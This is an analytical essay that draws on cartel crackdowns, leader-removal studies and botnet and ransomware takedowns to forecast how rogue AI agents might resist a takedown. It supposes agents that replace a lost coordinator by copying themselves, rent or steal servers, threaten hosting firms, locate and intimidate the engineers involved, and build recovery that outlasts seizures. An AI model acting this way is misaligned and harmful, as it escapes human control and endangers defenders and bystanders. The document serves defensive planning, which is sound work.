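| Followers avenge a dead leader | Grief, loyalty and anger | Only if training produced a similar disposition |
| Harm to bystanders creates new fighters | Recruitment and local sympathy | Agents multiply by copying, though angry people might help them |
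| Groups with local support survive longer | Neighbours who provide shelter and money | Weakly, since agents can rent or steal servers from strangers |
| Young groups collapse without their leader | Charisma, secrecy and untrained successors | Weakly, if a copy with the same records can take over |
| Followers attack more freely | A leader who had restrained them | Strongly, if a coordinating agent imposes limits that the others would not keep |

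Price's explanation of why groups collapse is the least promising for defenders. He argues that terrorist groups are fragile because they are violent, secretive and built on values that a charismatic leader has to articulate. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but they replace their leaders easily because money attracts successors. A population of agents might replace its coordinator even more easily, by starting another copy of the same model with the same files. The new copy would be as capable as the old one and wouldn't need to win anyone's loyalty. Defenders could cause lasting disruption only if they also removed something hard to copy, such as the only record of where the other agents were or the key to a shared account.

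The loss of restraint that can follow a leader's removal is more likely to occur among AI agents too, although one of its causes is weaker among them. Human leaders and followers often want different things, whereas a coordinator and its workers may be copies of one model with the same dispositions. A coordinator can still know more than its workers, which could make it more cautious, as experience makes a veteran commander more cautious than a new recruit. For example, it may have learned that one server belongs to a hospital, or that attacks on utilities bring a harsher response, while a worker has only an instruction to get more computing power.

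Much would depend on what workers do when their instructions stop. Suppose 50 workers each propose two risky actions a day, and the coordinator approves one in ten, which makes 10 risky actions a day. Defenders then remove the coordinator. If every worker waits for approval, the number falls to zero. If 35 wait and 15 go ahead on their own, it rises to 30. In the second case, most of the workers are idle but the number of risky actions has tripled. From outside, the increase would look much like retaliation, even though no agent wanted revenge or was trying to deter anyone.

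A population of agents may also have no coordinator, only a shared message board like the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. Rigterink found that losing a leader has a larger effect in centrally controlled groups, which suggests that removing one member of a loose network would change little. According to a War on the Rocks critique of Jordan's book, bin Laden's death likewise had little impact on al-Qaida's affiliates in the Sahel because his control over them was already limited. Closing the message board would disrupt the agents more than removing any one of them, but it would also cut them off from any warnings or limits they had been passing to one another.

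Forecasts about agents should not use the percentages from these studies. Rigterink found a rise of 48% to 70% for armed groups over months, while agents could replace a coordinator or act without one in minutes. Her evidence still gives planners a reason to find out, before removing a coordinating agent, whether it has been directing or limiting the harm.

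## Comparing with criminal organisations under crackdowns

Insurgents usually want to govern, while drug traffickers and mafias mostly want the government to leave them alone while they make money. A rogue agent would probably want something similar to the traffickers and mafias. An agent that earns money from stolen servers does better if cloud companies stop cancelling its accounts, and better still if they never notice it, but it has no use for territory or political power.

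A group with such modest aims seems to have little to gain by attacking the state, and most criminal organisations usually avoid it. But under the kind of pressure that a takedown would put on agents, some have murdered ministers, blown up an airliner and brought one of the world's largest cities to a standstill.

### Why traffickers fight the state

Benjamin Lessing tried to explain such attacks in *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017). In his account, a cartel facing a crackdown can hide, by keeping quiet and paying officials to look away, or it can fight. Fighting may frighten political leaders into changing a policy, which Lessing calls violent lobbying. It may also frighten officers into taking a bribe instead of making an arrest, which he calls violent corruption.

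Fighting the state uses up a cartel's gunmen and weapons, and it may provoke the state into using more force. How much more depends on what the state was already doing. If the police are trying to destroy every cartel, violent or not, they have little left to threaten a violent one with. Under conditional repression, they hold some force in reserve for cartels that attack.

Suppose a cartel earns 100 a month. Fighting the police spares it a quarter of the losses they would otherwise inflict, but costs it 10 in gunmen and weapons.

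| Police policy | Losses if the cartel is quiet | Losses if it is violent, before the quarter it avoids | What it keeps by hiding | What it keeps by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild towards everyone | 20 | 20 | 80 | 75 |
| Harsh towards everyone | 60 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Harsh, and harsher towards violent cartels | 60 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

A harsher crackdown makes fighting worthwhile, but an extra penalty for violence makes hiding the better choice again, even though the police have not eased off. Conditional repression can therefore work without being lenient, as long as the state treats violent groups sufficiently more harshly than quiet ones.

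Lessing (2017), in *Bribes and bullets*, adds corruption to the model. He argues that threats help a trafficker bargain over the bribe, although people usually think of bribery and violence as alternatives. An officer who could do $10,000 of damage to a trafficker might accept $5,000 to look away. If a crackdown lets the officer do $40,000 of damage, the bribe might rise to $20,000, but the trafficker's reputation for killing officers might bring it back down. Lessing concludes that cartels answer a crackdown with more violence when corruption is widespread enough and the state does too little to single out violent groups.

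The extra punishment also has to fall on the group that committed the violence. If police raid every cartel whenever violence rises, a quiet cartel suffers for its rivals' attacks and gains nothing from restraint. It might even stage an attack and let a rival take the blame.

### Colombia's war over extradition

In April 1984, gunmen working for the Medellín cartel killed Colombia's justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla. The government responded by sending traffickers to the United States for trial. Pablo Escobar and other leaders, calling themselves the Extraditables, said they preferred a grave in Colombia to a prison cell in the United States.

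The worst violence began after gunmen murdered the leading presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán, in August 1989. President Virgilio Barco revived extradition by decree and started an all-out campaign against the cartel. That November, a bomb on an Avianca airliner killed all 107 people on board. In December, a bomb outside the security service's headquarters in Bogotá killed more than 50. The cartel also paid bounties for killing police officers, hundreds of whom died.

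The Colombian government made concessions. From September 1990, President César Gaviria offered shorter sentences and protection from extradition to traffickers who surrendered and confessed, while the cartel held prominent journalists hostage to get better terms. In June 1991, the assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and was held in a prison he had helped design.

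Few campaigns of criminal violence have won as much as Escobar's. His demand was narrow, the government could grant it, and a constitutional ban on extradition was more credible than a minister's promise. Bribery and nationalist objections to the extradition treaty also influenced the vote, so the bombings may not fully explain the result. The settlement did not last. Escobar kept running his business from prison, escaped in July 1992 when the government tried to move him, and resumed bombing. Police killed him in December 1993.

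The rival Cali cartel had relied mainly on bribes, and the government put much less pressure on it while hunting Escobar. In Lessing's account, Colombia moved towards conditional repression after Escobar's death, and traffickers turned from confrontation to hiding. The country restored extradition in 1997 and later sent hundreds of people to the United States without facing another campaign like Escobar's. This fits the theory well, but by then the drug trade had also broken up into smaller groups, which may have been too weak to fight such a war.

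### Mexico and Rio de Janeiro

President Felipe Calderón sent 6,500 federal troops to the state of Michoacán in December 2006, and about 45,000 troops were fighting traffickers by 2011. The security forces had captured or killed 20 of the 37 men on the government's most-wanted list by January 2011, according to *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015). The campaign targeted all the cartels, whether or not they attacked the state. Violence between cartels and the state rose tenfold, according to Lessing's figures.

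Police in Rio de Janeiro changed their approach in late 2008. For decades, they had raided the favelas (poor neighbourhoods where gangs sold drugs), fought whoever was there and left. Now they began announcing which favela they would occupy next, which gave armed traffickers time to leave, and then stationed a permanent force there. Dealers who sold quietly often stayed in business, while those who fired on the police faced a much stronger response. Lessing found in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* that violence between the gangs and the state had fallen by 68% by 2012, to its lowest level in a decade.

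Rio is the more persuasive of the two cases, because the same police faced the same gangs before and after the change. But the growing economy and heavy state spending ahead of the World Cup and the Olympics may also have contributed to the gains, which did not last. Shootings returned as the programme grew and the state ran out of money, and in 2018 the federal government put an army general in charge of Rio's security.

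Three countries are too few to settle what causes cartels to fight. Pettersson's review of the book notes that, in Lessing's account, repression creates incentives for violence against the state but is not sufficient to cause it. InSight Crime, which reports on organised crime in Latin America, notes that the study is about attacks on the state, although Lessing thinks governments could apply the same approach to other crimes. Lessing also asks why so few governments have adopted the approach if it works. He suggests that leaders may not realise that an indiscriminate crackdown can provoke a war, or that reducing violence may not be their priority.

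### Bombings in Italy

On 30 January 1992, Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of hundreds of members of the Sicilian Mafia. In March, gunmen killed Salvo Lima, a politician the bosses had expected to protect them. In May, a bomb under a motorway killed Giovanni Falcone, the magistrate who had done most to build the case, along with his wife and three bodyguards. In July, a car bomb in Palermo killed Falcone's colleague Paolo Borsellino and five bodyguards.

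The government sent soldiers to Sicily and put Mafia prisoners in strict isolation to stop them running their organisations from their cells. Police arrested the leading boss, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993. The Mafia then attacked targets on the mainland that had nothing to do with the police. Bombs near the Uffizi gallery in Florence in May and at an art gallery in Milan in July each killed five people, and others damaged two churches in Rome.

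The killings of 1992 look partly like revenge, since they could not reverse the verdict. They may also have been meant to warn other magistrates. The bombs of 1993 were closer to extortion, because the government could still relax the prison rules. In November 1993, the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let more than 300 isolation orders lapse, and he later said he had hoped to prevent more bombs. Prosecutors spent years trying to prove that officials had made a deal with the Mafia, but Italy's highest court confirmed the officials' acquittals in 2023.

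The state mostly held firm. It kept the isolation regime, made it permanent in 2002, and went on arresting bosses. The attacks stopped after a plan to bomb police officers outside Rome's Olympic stadium failed. The Mafia had found that fighting made the crackdown worse, and Bernardo Provenzano, who became the dominant boss, told his men to avoid attention and get back to business.

### The São Paulo attacks of May 2006

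The First Command of the Capital, or PCC, is a gang that formed in São Paulo's prisons. On 11 May 2006, the state began moving 765 prisoners, including the gang's leaders, to a remote high-security prison. The next day, prisoners began revolts that spread to more than 70 prisons, while gang members outside attacked police stations, shot off-duty officers and burned buses. By Monday 15 May, schools and shops had closed and much of the city had shut down.

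Between 12 and 21 May, 564 people in the state died of gunshot wounds. Of these, 59 were police officers, prison guards or other officials, and 505 were civilians. Human rights investigators attributed many of the civilian killings to police officers and masked gunmen taking revenge in poor neighbourhoods. A forecast of only what the gang might do would have left out a large part of the harm.

It is still unclear whether the state gave way. On 14 May, officials flew a lawyer to meet the gang's leader, Marcos Camacho, in prison, and the attacks soon died down. The government denied making a deal. The concessions journalists reported were about prison conditions, and Camacho stayed in custody. The gang had asked for much less than Escobar did, and any bargain also gave it much less.

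### Two attempts to arrest Ovidio Guzmán

The Mexican government tried twice to arrest Ovidio Guzmán, a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former head of the Sinaloa cartel. The two attempts are close to a controlled comparison because they had the same target.

| | 17 October 2019 | 5 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A house in the city of Culiacán | Jesús María, a small town outside Culiacán |
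| Preparation | A hasty raid by a small force | Months of planning, with helicopters ready |
| The cartel's response | Roadblocks, a prison break and an attack on housing for soldiers' families | Roadblocks, and gunfire at aircraft in Culiacán's airport |
| Deaths | 13 or 14 | 29, including 10 soldiers |
| Result | Soldiers released him within hours | A helicopter took him away, and Mexico extradited him that September |

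In 2019, the gunmen could bargain for Guzmán's release because he was still in the city, the soldiers could free him at once, and the violence would probably stop if they did. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador defended the release, saying that capturing one criminal could not be worth more than people's lives. In 2023, the gunmen used many of the same tactics, but the army got Guzmán out of their reach before they could force his release. The largest attacks ended within about a day.

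More people died when the state refused to release the prisoner, although most of them were soldiers and suspected gunmen killed in battles around the arrest. The release in 2019 may have taught the cartel that such attacks work. The two cases cannot prove this, because cartels had blocked roads to obstruct arrests long before 2019. They do suggest that it matters how quickly the state moves a prisoner away, because violence can reverse an arrest only while the prisoner is within the cartel's reach.

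### The killing of Nemesio Oseguera

On 22 February 2026, Mexican soldiers tracked down Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, in the town of Tapalpa. He died of his wounds on the way to Mexico City. According to Michigan Public's *A day after the Mexican military killed a drug lord* (2026), the cartel set up more than 250 roadblocks across 20 states and burned vehicles. More than 70 people died in the raid and its aftermath.

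Latin Times reports that officials counted 27 attacks on security forces in the state of Jalisco after the raid. The attacks killed 25 members of the National Guard, a prison guard, an official from the prosecutor's office and one civilian, and 30 suspected criminals died in the fighting. Guadalajara, Mexico's second-largest city, almost shut down, and more than 1,000 people spent the night in buses at its zoo.

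Some of the violence may have had a practical purpose, even though it looks like revenge because roadblocks could not bring Oseguera back to life. DW (2026) reports that the attacks on the National Guard happened during the raid, when some gunmen may have thought they could still free him or delay the soldiers. Lost restraint is also a poor explanation for at least part of the violence, because someone was directing it. Michigan Public reports that another senior cartel member was coordinating attacks and offering more than $1,000 for each dead soldier, until soldiers killed him too.

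The state kept up its campaign against the cartel. Ferri (2026), in *Six months without El Mencho in Mexico*, describes an "insistent state offensive" and the arrest of several other leading figures in the cartel. In November, security forces in Sinaloa captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, one of the FBI's ten most wanted fugitives. Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11* (2026) describes a firefight with his gunmen and widespread chaos, and PBS News' *Mexico detains top cartel boss 'El Chapo Isidro'* (2026) also links the burst of violence to his capture.

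Cases like these are a biased sample, because an arrest that provokes no violence rarely makes international news. Mexico captured or killed 18 cartel leaders and 119 of their lieutenants between December 2006 and the end of 2010, and most of those operations did not lead to violence on the scale of February 2026. Estimating the usual effect requires a study that also includes the arrests that provoked no violence.

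### What removing leaders does to violence

For each municipality where one of those 137 captures or killings took place, Calderón and colleagues built a comparison from other municipalities whose combined homicide trend had closely matched its own beforehand. Death certificates do not record whether a cartel was responsible, so the researchers used killings of men aged 15 to 39 as a proxy. These closely followed the government's own count of killings among traffickers.

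In the six months after the loss of a leader, these killings rose by 31% to 37%, depending on the comparison. Killings among the rest of the population rose by about 34%, and in neighbouring municipalities they rose by 30% to 34%, but only in the second six months. The loss of a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. The results for leaders are less certain than they look, because they come from only 13 municipalities.

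Little of this rise can be called retaliation against the state. Fighting between traffickers and the state accounted for less than 10% of the deaths in the government's records, and Calderón and colleagues had too little data to estimate how captures affected such fighting. They suggest that when a cartel loses its leader, rivals move in and its own members fight over the succession. Local cells cut off from long-distance trafficking may also turn to kidnapping and extortion. This shift resembles the loss of restraint that Rigterink found among armed groups in Pakistan, and it could explain why people outside the trade suffer later and farther away.

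Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied crackdowns in general rather than the loss of leaders. Mayors from the president's party, the PAN, were more likely to support his campaign against drug traffickers. Dell compared places where a PAN candidate had narrowly won with places where one had narrowly lost, since chance largely decides close elections. After a PAN victory, there were 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants. Traffickers killing each other made up over 85% of drug-related violence, and the increase was concentrated in places that were valuable for smuggling. Confrontations between police and criminals also rose substantially, so crackdowns led to more fighting with the state, though this was a small part of the total. That increase may include raids the police started, so it doesn't measure retaliation either.

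Crackdowns also moved the trade elsewhere. Dell predicted which roads traffickers would use to avoid places with new PAN mayors. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Agents that lose their accounts at one hosting company might likewise move to another whose customers had no part in the takedown.

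Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that violence fell temporarily after the removal of a mid-level leader, and after arrests but not killings. In the longer term it rose, as groups broke up and new ones formed to meet the demand for drugs. Calderón and colleagues found no such fall after the loss of a lieutenant, so the evidence that removing mid-level figures reduces violence is mixed. Neither study gives reason to expect less violence after the removal of the top leader.

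### Where the comparison fails

Much of the violence in Mexico is over places that cannot move, such as ports and border crossings. Agents can usually replace a lost server, so they have less reason to fight for one. But an agent that needs one of the few clusters able to run its model might defend that cluster much as a cartel defends a port.

Bribery is central to Lessing's explanation, because a crackdown lets officers demand larger bribes. Cloud companies cancel most fraudulent accounts with automatic systems, which can't be bribed or threatened. A small hosting firm that takes a fee to ignore complaints is more like a corrupt police station, and an agent might threaten its owner to keep the fee down.

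States and criminal groups can bargain over how prisoners are treated. The Sicilian and São Paulo attacks were partly about the treatment of people the state had already caught, who were still alive to benefit from concessions. A state can also vary the severity of punishment, from an ordinary cell to isolation or extradition, which makes it easier to treat violent groups more harshly than quiet ones. Defenders who delete an agent can't offer to treat it better. They could have similar leverage only if they kept a copy and the remaining agents cared what happened to it.

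Traffickers and the people who pursue them are both vulnerable through their families. The gunmen in Culiacán put pressure on soldiers by attacking the place where the soldiers' wives and children lived. Rogue agents have no families, but the engineers and officials who run a takedown do. An agent could find their home addresses fairly easily, though it would probably need to hire or deceive a person to physically harm anyone.

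## Comparing with botnet and ransomware takedowns

A rogue agent has no gunmen, so it would have to do most of its harm over a network. Botnet and ransomware operators are the criminals whose methods come closest to this. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, cameras or other devices that an operator controls through command servers. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. Both businesses hide on other people's machines in many countries. Police and technology companies have tried for about two decades to remove them by seizing servers and domain names, arresting operators and cleaning infected machines.

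Most operators have responded to takedowns by rebuilding or disappearing. Some have retaliated, usually with a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of machines send a target more traffic than it can handle.

### How a spammer closed an anti-spam company

Blue Security, an Israeli company, had about 450,000 members in 2006. *Blue Security offloads DoS attack onto blogs* (Leyden, 2006) describes the small program that members installed to flood spammers' websites with requests to stop. Spammers could avoid the requests by using a tool to remove members' addresses from their mailing lists. In early May, a spammer known as PharmaMaster instead used the tool to identify members. According to TechSpot, PharmaMaster threatened to send them even more spam unless they uninstalled the program, and then attacked the company's servers.

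The servers were at five hosting companies, and a report on the Information Security News mailing list put the flood at up to 2 gigabytes per second. The flood also disrupted Tucows, a large domain registrar. Its chief executive said that hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers suffered, according to another article on the list. Blue Security then pointed its homepage at its old blog, and PharmaMaster attacked the blog's host. Two blogging services went down for nearly eight hours. One of them had more than 1.8 million blogs, according to iTnews' *Blue Security site recovers from attack*. Leyden links the blog outages partly to Blue Security's own mistakes, since redirecting the homepage brought the flood to a host with many other customers.

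Blue Security closed its service on 16 May, explaining that the attacks would resume if it carried on. Krebs (2006) reported in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* that the attackers escalated within hours, knocking the company's farewell message and thousands more websites offline. The earlier floods were a reprisal meant to deter the company, and they worked. The later ones could gain nothing more from it, though they may have warned others not to start a similar service. They also suggest that giving in gave Blue Security no assurance that the attacks would stop.

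The case is unusual because the defender was a small company that could end the dispute by closing a product. A coalition of governments and cloud companies would be much harder to force to give up, because no single member could give up on behalf of the others.

### Counterattacks built into malware

The Storm botnet appeared in January 2007 and spread through emails with false headlines. Its machines relayed orders to one another, so defenders could not disable it by seizing one server. That summer, universities found that scanning their own networks for infected computers could provoke an attack. When a scanner reached a Storm machine, the rest of the botnet flooded the scanner with traffic, sometimes for more than a day, according to InformationWeek's *Storm Botnet Puts Up Defenses And Starts Attacking Back*. A security group for universities warned roughly 200 member institutions.

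*Storm Worm's DDoS Attitude* (Danchev, 2007) quotes the security firm SecureWorks, which found that anyone who probed more than four of the botnet's proxy servers within ten seconds received a flood of traffic for about two hours. That regularity suggests that a program launched the flood. The cause of other attacks is less clear. In Dark Reading's *Massive botnet can launch denial-of-service attacks on those who threaten it*, one specialist describes 10,000 machines attacking a researcher within five seconds, but Joe Stewart of SecureWorks could not tell whether the reprisals were automatic or came from someone reading logs. *Storm worm strikes back at security pros* (Greene, 2007) reports that some researchers lost their internet access for days.

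Every machine that joined a flood revealed its address to the victim. Danchev argues that the operators accepted this because they had more infected machines than they needed. Some estimates put the botnet at 50 million machines. A specialist at IBM called that figure wildly inaccurate and thought the botnet might have as many as 9 million, while Stewart said it had never had more than 1 million. Agents that run on a few dozen powerful servers could not risk exposing them so freely, although they could hijack weaker devices to send the floods.

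The counterattacks did not save Storm. In September 2007, Microsoft started removing it with the cleaning tool included in monthly Windows updates. The tool worked from inside each infected computer, so it avoided the outside probing that triggered counterattacks. Storm had almost vanished by the end of 2008.

Some malware instead punishes the owner of the infected machine. Jigsaw, a ransomware program from 2016, deleted files every hour until the victim paid, and 1,000 at once if the victim restarted the program. Its ransom note explained this penalty in advance, so the penalty also worked as a threat. Rombertik, which researchers described in 2015, tried to make a computer unusable if it detected tampering with its code. These are simple forms of the automatic retaliation that the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to provide. As with any fixed rule, defenders can study them on a spare machine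 and find a way around them. Researchers soon released a free tool that unlocked the files Jigsaw had encrypted, with instructions to stop the program first.

Automatic attacks can also hit the wrong target. Sophos describes Storm flooding the websites of a rival spam operation. The rivals apparently pointed their domain records to Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, and the botnet attacked Spamhaus after its target list picked up the new address. Agents that automatically retaliated against whoever seemed to be removing them might be just as easy to redirect.

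People, not programs, launched the other reprisals in these cases.

### Attacks on people who expose operators

Many of those reprisals targeted individuals or small organisations that had named or blocked criminals. In September 2007, scammers flooded aa419.org with traffic after its volunteers had listed more than 18,000 fraudulent websites. The traffic reached almost 400 gigabytes an hour, and the hosting company took the site offline, according to a post by Danchev (2007).

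In March 2013, Spamhaus added addresses belonging to CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company, to its list of spam sources. A denial-of-service attack that began on 18 March knocked the Spamhaus website offline and eventually reached about 300 gigabits per second, the largest publicly reported at the time. The attackers also targeted Cloudflare, which had begun protecting the site, and internet exchanges that carried its traffic. Spamhaus did not withdraw the listings. Spanish police arrested a man who had presented himself as CyberBunker's spokesman, and a London teenager later pleaded guilty to taking part.

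Brian Krebs, the journalist who had covered Blue Security's closure, became a target himself. In September 2016, he exposed vDOS, a business that sold denial-of-service attacks, and Israeli police arrested two 18-year-old suspects. Within two weeks, about 620 gigabits per second of traffic hit his website. Much of it came from Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, and some of the requests contained a call to free one of the suspects. The company that had been protecting the site for free withdrew because of the expense, and the site stayed offline for about three days until Google took over its protection. The attack did not free anyone or bring vDOS back.

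The most personal response came from the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that grew to more than 2 million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, in late 2025. The network company Lumen began cutting off Kimwolf's command servers in October. The operators restored them within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. They also put a profane greeting to Lumen in their attack traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*.

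The operators reacted more aggressively after Krebs published research by Benjamin Brundage, whose company had found how the botnet was spreading. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that within hours of the article's publication on 2 January 2026, an operator called Dort opened a chat server that published both men's personal details and violent threats. Floods of traffic and email followed. In February, a hoax report brought police to Brundage's home, a tactic known as swatting, which can get someone shot. Dort claimed responsibility for at least two swatting attacks on him. An agent would not need to hire anyone to do this, since a convincing phone call could be enough.

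By the time the article appeared, most of the companies whose weaknesses Kimwolf exploited had already fixed them. The harassment could not restore the botnet's growth, so it looks mainly like revenge, though it might also have discouraged other researchers. It did not help the operator stay hidden. Krebs investigated Dort's identity and published a name on 28 February. Authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets on 19 March, and Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May. He had told Krebs that someone was impersonating him.

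Kimwolf's operators could have caused a public emergency, but they used the botnet mostly for business, rivalry and intimidation. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that US prosecutors tied it to floods of traffic of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the volume that hit Krebs in 2016. CyberScoop found early in 2026 that the operators had not targeted critical infrastructure, and that servers for the game Minecraft were among their favourite targets.

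### ALPHV's answer to the FBI

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was the world's second most prolific ransomware group in 2023. A core team maintained the software, while independent affiliates broke into companies and kept most of each ransom. The group's rules discouraged attacks on hospitals.

ALPHV/Blackcat's website went offline for about five days in early December. On 19 December, the FBI announced that it had infiltrated the group's network and seized several of its sites. The FBI had also built a tool for unlocking files and offered it to more than 500 victims, sparing some of them ransom demands totaling about $68 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*.

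ALPHV responded the same day. The group and the FBI both held the cryptographic keys to its address on Tor, a network that hides where servers are, so each could replace the other's page. The group briefly regained the address and posted a message, quoted in part by KrebsOnSecurity (2023). It said that because of the FBI's actions, affiliates could now attack "hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere" outside Russia and its neighbours. The group also raised the affiliates' share of ransoms from the usual 60–80% to 90%, and claimed that 3,000 more victims would now never receive their decryption keys.

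On 12 February 2024, an intruder used stolen credentials to enter Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims and payments across the United States. The remote-access system did not require a second form of identification, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), by the chief executive of Change's parent company, UnitedHealth. The intruder copied data for nine days and then encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again, but on 1 May Change was handling only about 86% of its usual payments.

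The breach affected about 192.7 million people, according to the final count in Becker's (*Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*). UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's core team then closed the operation without paying the affiliate, who took the stolen data to another group, RansomHub, for a second extortion attempt, according to HIPAA Journal.

### Retaliation, profit or lost restraint

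If the FBI's operation caused the Change Healthcare attack, the attack is the most harmful reprisal in the history of botnet and ransomware takedowns. The best evidence for a connection is the group's message, in which it blamed the FBI for the new rules. A February 2024 update to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the group had listed since mid-December. The update describes this as likely a response to the administrator's post.

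The advisory does not give health care's earlier share of victims, so it cannot show how much difference the post made. If the share had risen from 20% to 30%, for example, the increase would account for about seven of 70 victims. ALPHV's affiliates had also attacked health care before the FBI acted. In early 2023, the group extorted a Pennsylvania hospital network by publishing photographs of cancer patients.

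Profit explains the attack itself better than revenge does. The intruder got in through a weak login, spent days stealing data that would increase the pressure to pay, and asked for money. No one is known to have demanded that the FBI stop. The new terms also made the attack more attractive by raising the affiliate's share of a ransom from 80% to 90%. On a $22 million ransom, that would have been an extra $2.2 million if the core team had paid the affiliate.

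ALPHV's removal of its hospital rule may still have influenced the choice of victim. It resembles the loss of restraint that followed drone strikes in Pakistan, except that ALPHV's leaders had not lost control of their followers. They dropped the rule deliberately and, as with the higher commission, did so to keep affiliates who had good reason to leave a group the FBI had infiltrated. The most plausible account is that the takedown led the group to drop a weak restriction, and that an affiliate looking for money then attacked a company the restriction might have protected. A planner should include this kind of harm in the expected damage from a takedown, even if nobody intends it as punishment.

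It is also unclear whether attacks on TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to install ransomware, provoked retaliation. US Cyber Command and a coalition led by Microsoft separately attacked it in the autumn of 2020. On 28 October, US agencies warned of an imminent ransomware threat to hospitals, and messages that leaked later included a plan to attack more than 400 of them. Some observers suspected retaliation. But the ransomware involved, Ryuk, had already forced three Alabama hospitals to turn patients away in October 2019, and hospitals were attractive victims during a pandemic because they urgently needed working systems.

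### Threats with little behind them

People from the TrickBot operation also worked for Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared its full support for the Russian government and threatened to attack the critical infrastructure of anyone who organised a cyberattack or war against Russia. It soon softened this statement, saying it was not allied with any government but would respond to Western attacks on infrastructure in Russian-speaking regions.

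Volunteers organised by Ukraine started attacking Russian government and bank websites that same weekend, but Conti carried out no identifiable reprisal. A Ukrainian researcher leaked tens of thousands of the group's internal messages, and by the summer Conti had shut down under that name. Its attack on the government of Costa Rica in April disrupted tax collection and customs and led the new president to declare a national emergency. The attack showed that Conti could seriously harm a state, but it was not the threatened reprisal, because Conti demanded a ransom and Costa Rica had not attacked Russia.

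In February 2024, police from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group, and took over the site where it published stolen data. Its leader had a new site running within five days and promised to attack government targets more often. In May, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the group's average number of monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% since the operation, and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. LockBit continued to attack, but no clear campaign against governments followed. Making a threat takes little effort, and a group that has just lost its servers needs to persuade its affiliates that it is still in business.

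### Rebuilding and silence

During the 2020 operation, Microsoft identified 128 TrickBot servers and disabled 120 of them. The operators set up 59 of the 128 after the operation began. They spent the weeks of the operation replacing servers and moving to other malware, and TrickBot stayed in use for more than a year afterward.

Emotet infected computers through email and sold access to them. Police in eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021, and in April they used its own update system to delete it from infected machines. No public reprisal followed, and Emotet did not reappear until November, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing it again.

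Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns coordinated by Europol, has targeted malware that attackers use to get into computers before installing ransomware. Its first phase, in May 2024, disabled more than 100 servers and led to four arrests. Later phases in 2025 took down hundreds more servers. Bumblebee, one of the targeted programs, returned in October 2024, and DanaBot, which police hit in May 2025, was back by November. These operations provoked no publicly known attack on police or bystanders.

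Smaller botnets show the same pattern. Aisuru, the forerunner of Kimwolf, fell silent after researchers exposed it in September 2024 and came back the next month in a new version, according to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025). *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) found that Moobot was still launching attacks in August 2026, more than two years after a court-authorised operation against it. Other operators stop. The proxy service 911 S5, which routed customers' traffic through infected computers, closed ten days after an exposé in July 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity, though hackers had also broken into it.

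Some operators prepare to recover from a takedown before one happens. A version of Kimwolf that was active in February 2026, a month before the seizures, looked up its command servers through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of computers. Police cannot seize an entry there as they would an ordinary domain name. If the lookup failed, the malware used a hidden address on Tor. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that different people may have made this version. Automatic recovery is more useful to a profit-seeking operation than Storm's automatic floods because it preserves income without drawing attention to the infected machines.

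A takedown can also benefit a rival. Chris Formosa, an engineer at Lumen, told CyberScoop that the seizure of the botnet Rapper Bot in August 2025 helped Aisuru and Kimwolf reach full strength. After Brundage's disclosure slowed Kimwolf, other botnets copied its methods and competed for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Attacks may therefore increase after a takedown even if the original operators are gone.

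### Comparing the responses

| Action by defenders | Response | Target | Damage | How soon the operation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Security's complaints to spammers, 2006 | Threats and floods | The company and its hosts | Company's service closed; blogs offline for nearly eight hours | It never went down |
| Probes of Storm, 2007 | Floods, at least partly automatic | Researchers and universities | Connections lost for hours or days | It never went down, but faded in 2008 |
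| Spamhaus's listing of CyberBunker, 2013 | Floods of up to 300 gigabits per second | Spamhaus and the networks serving it | Website offline, some wider disruption | The listings stayed in place |
| Exposure of vDOS and arrests, 2016 | A flood of about 620 gigabits per second | Brian Krebs | Website offline for about three days | It did not return |
| TrickBot, 2020 | New servers; later attacks on hospitals, motive disputed | Hospitals, if this was retaliation | Unclear how much the takedown caused | Days to weeks |
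| Emotet, 2021 | None known | None | None known | About ten months |
| ALPHV, December 2023 | Hospital rule dropped, affiliates' share raised | Health care and other infrastructure | Possibly the Change Healthcare attack | Days, then closed in March 2024 |
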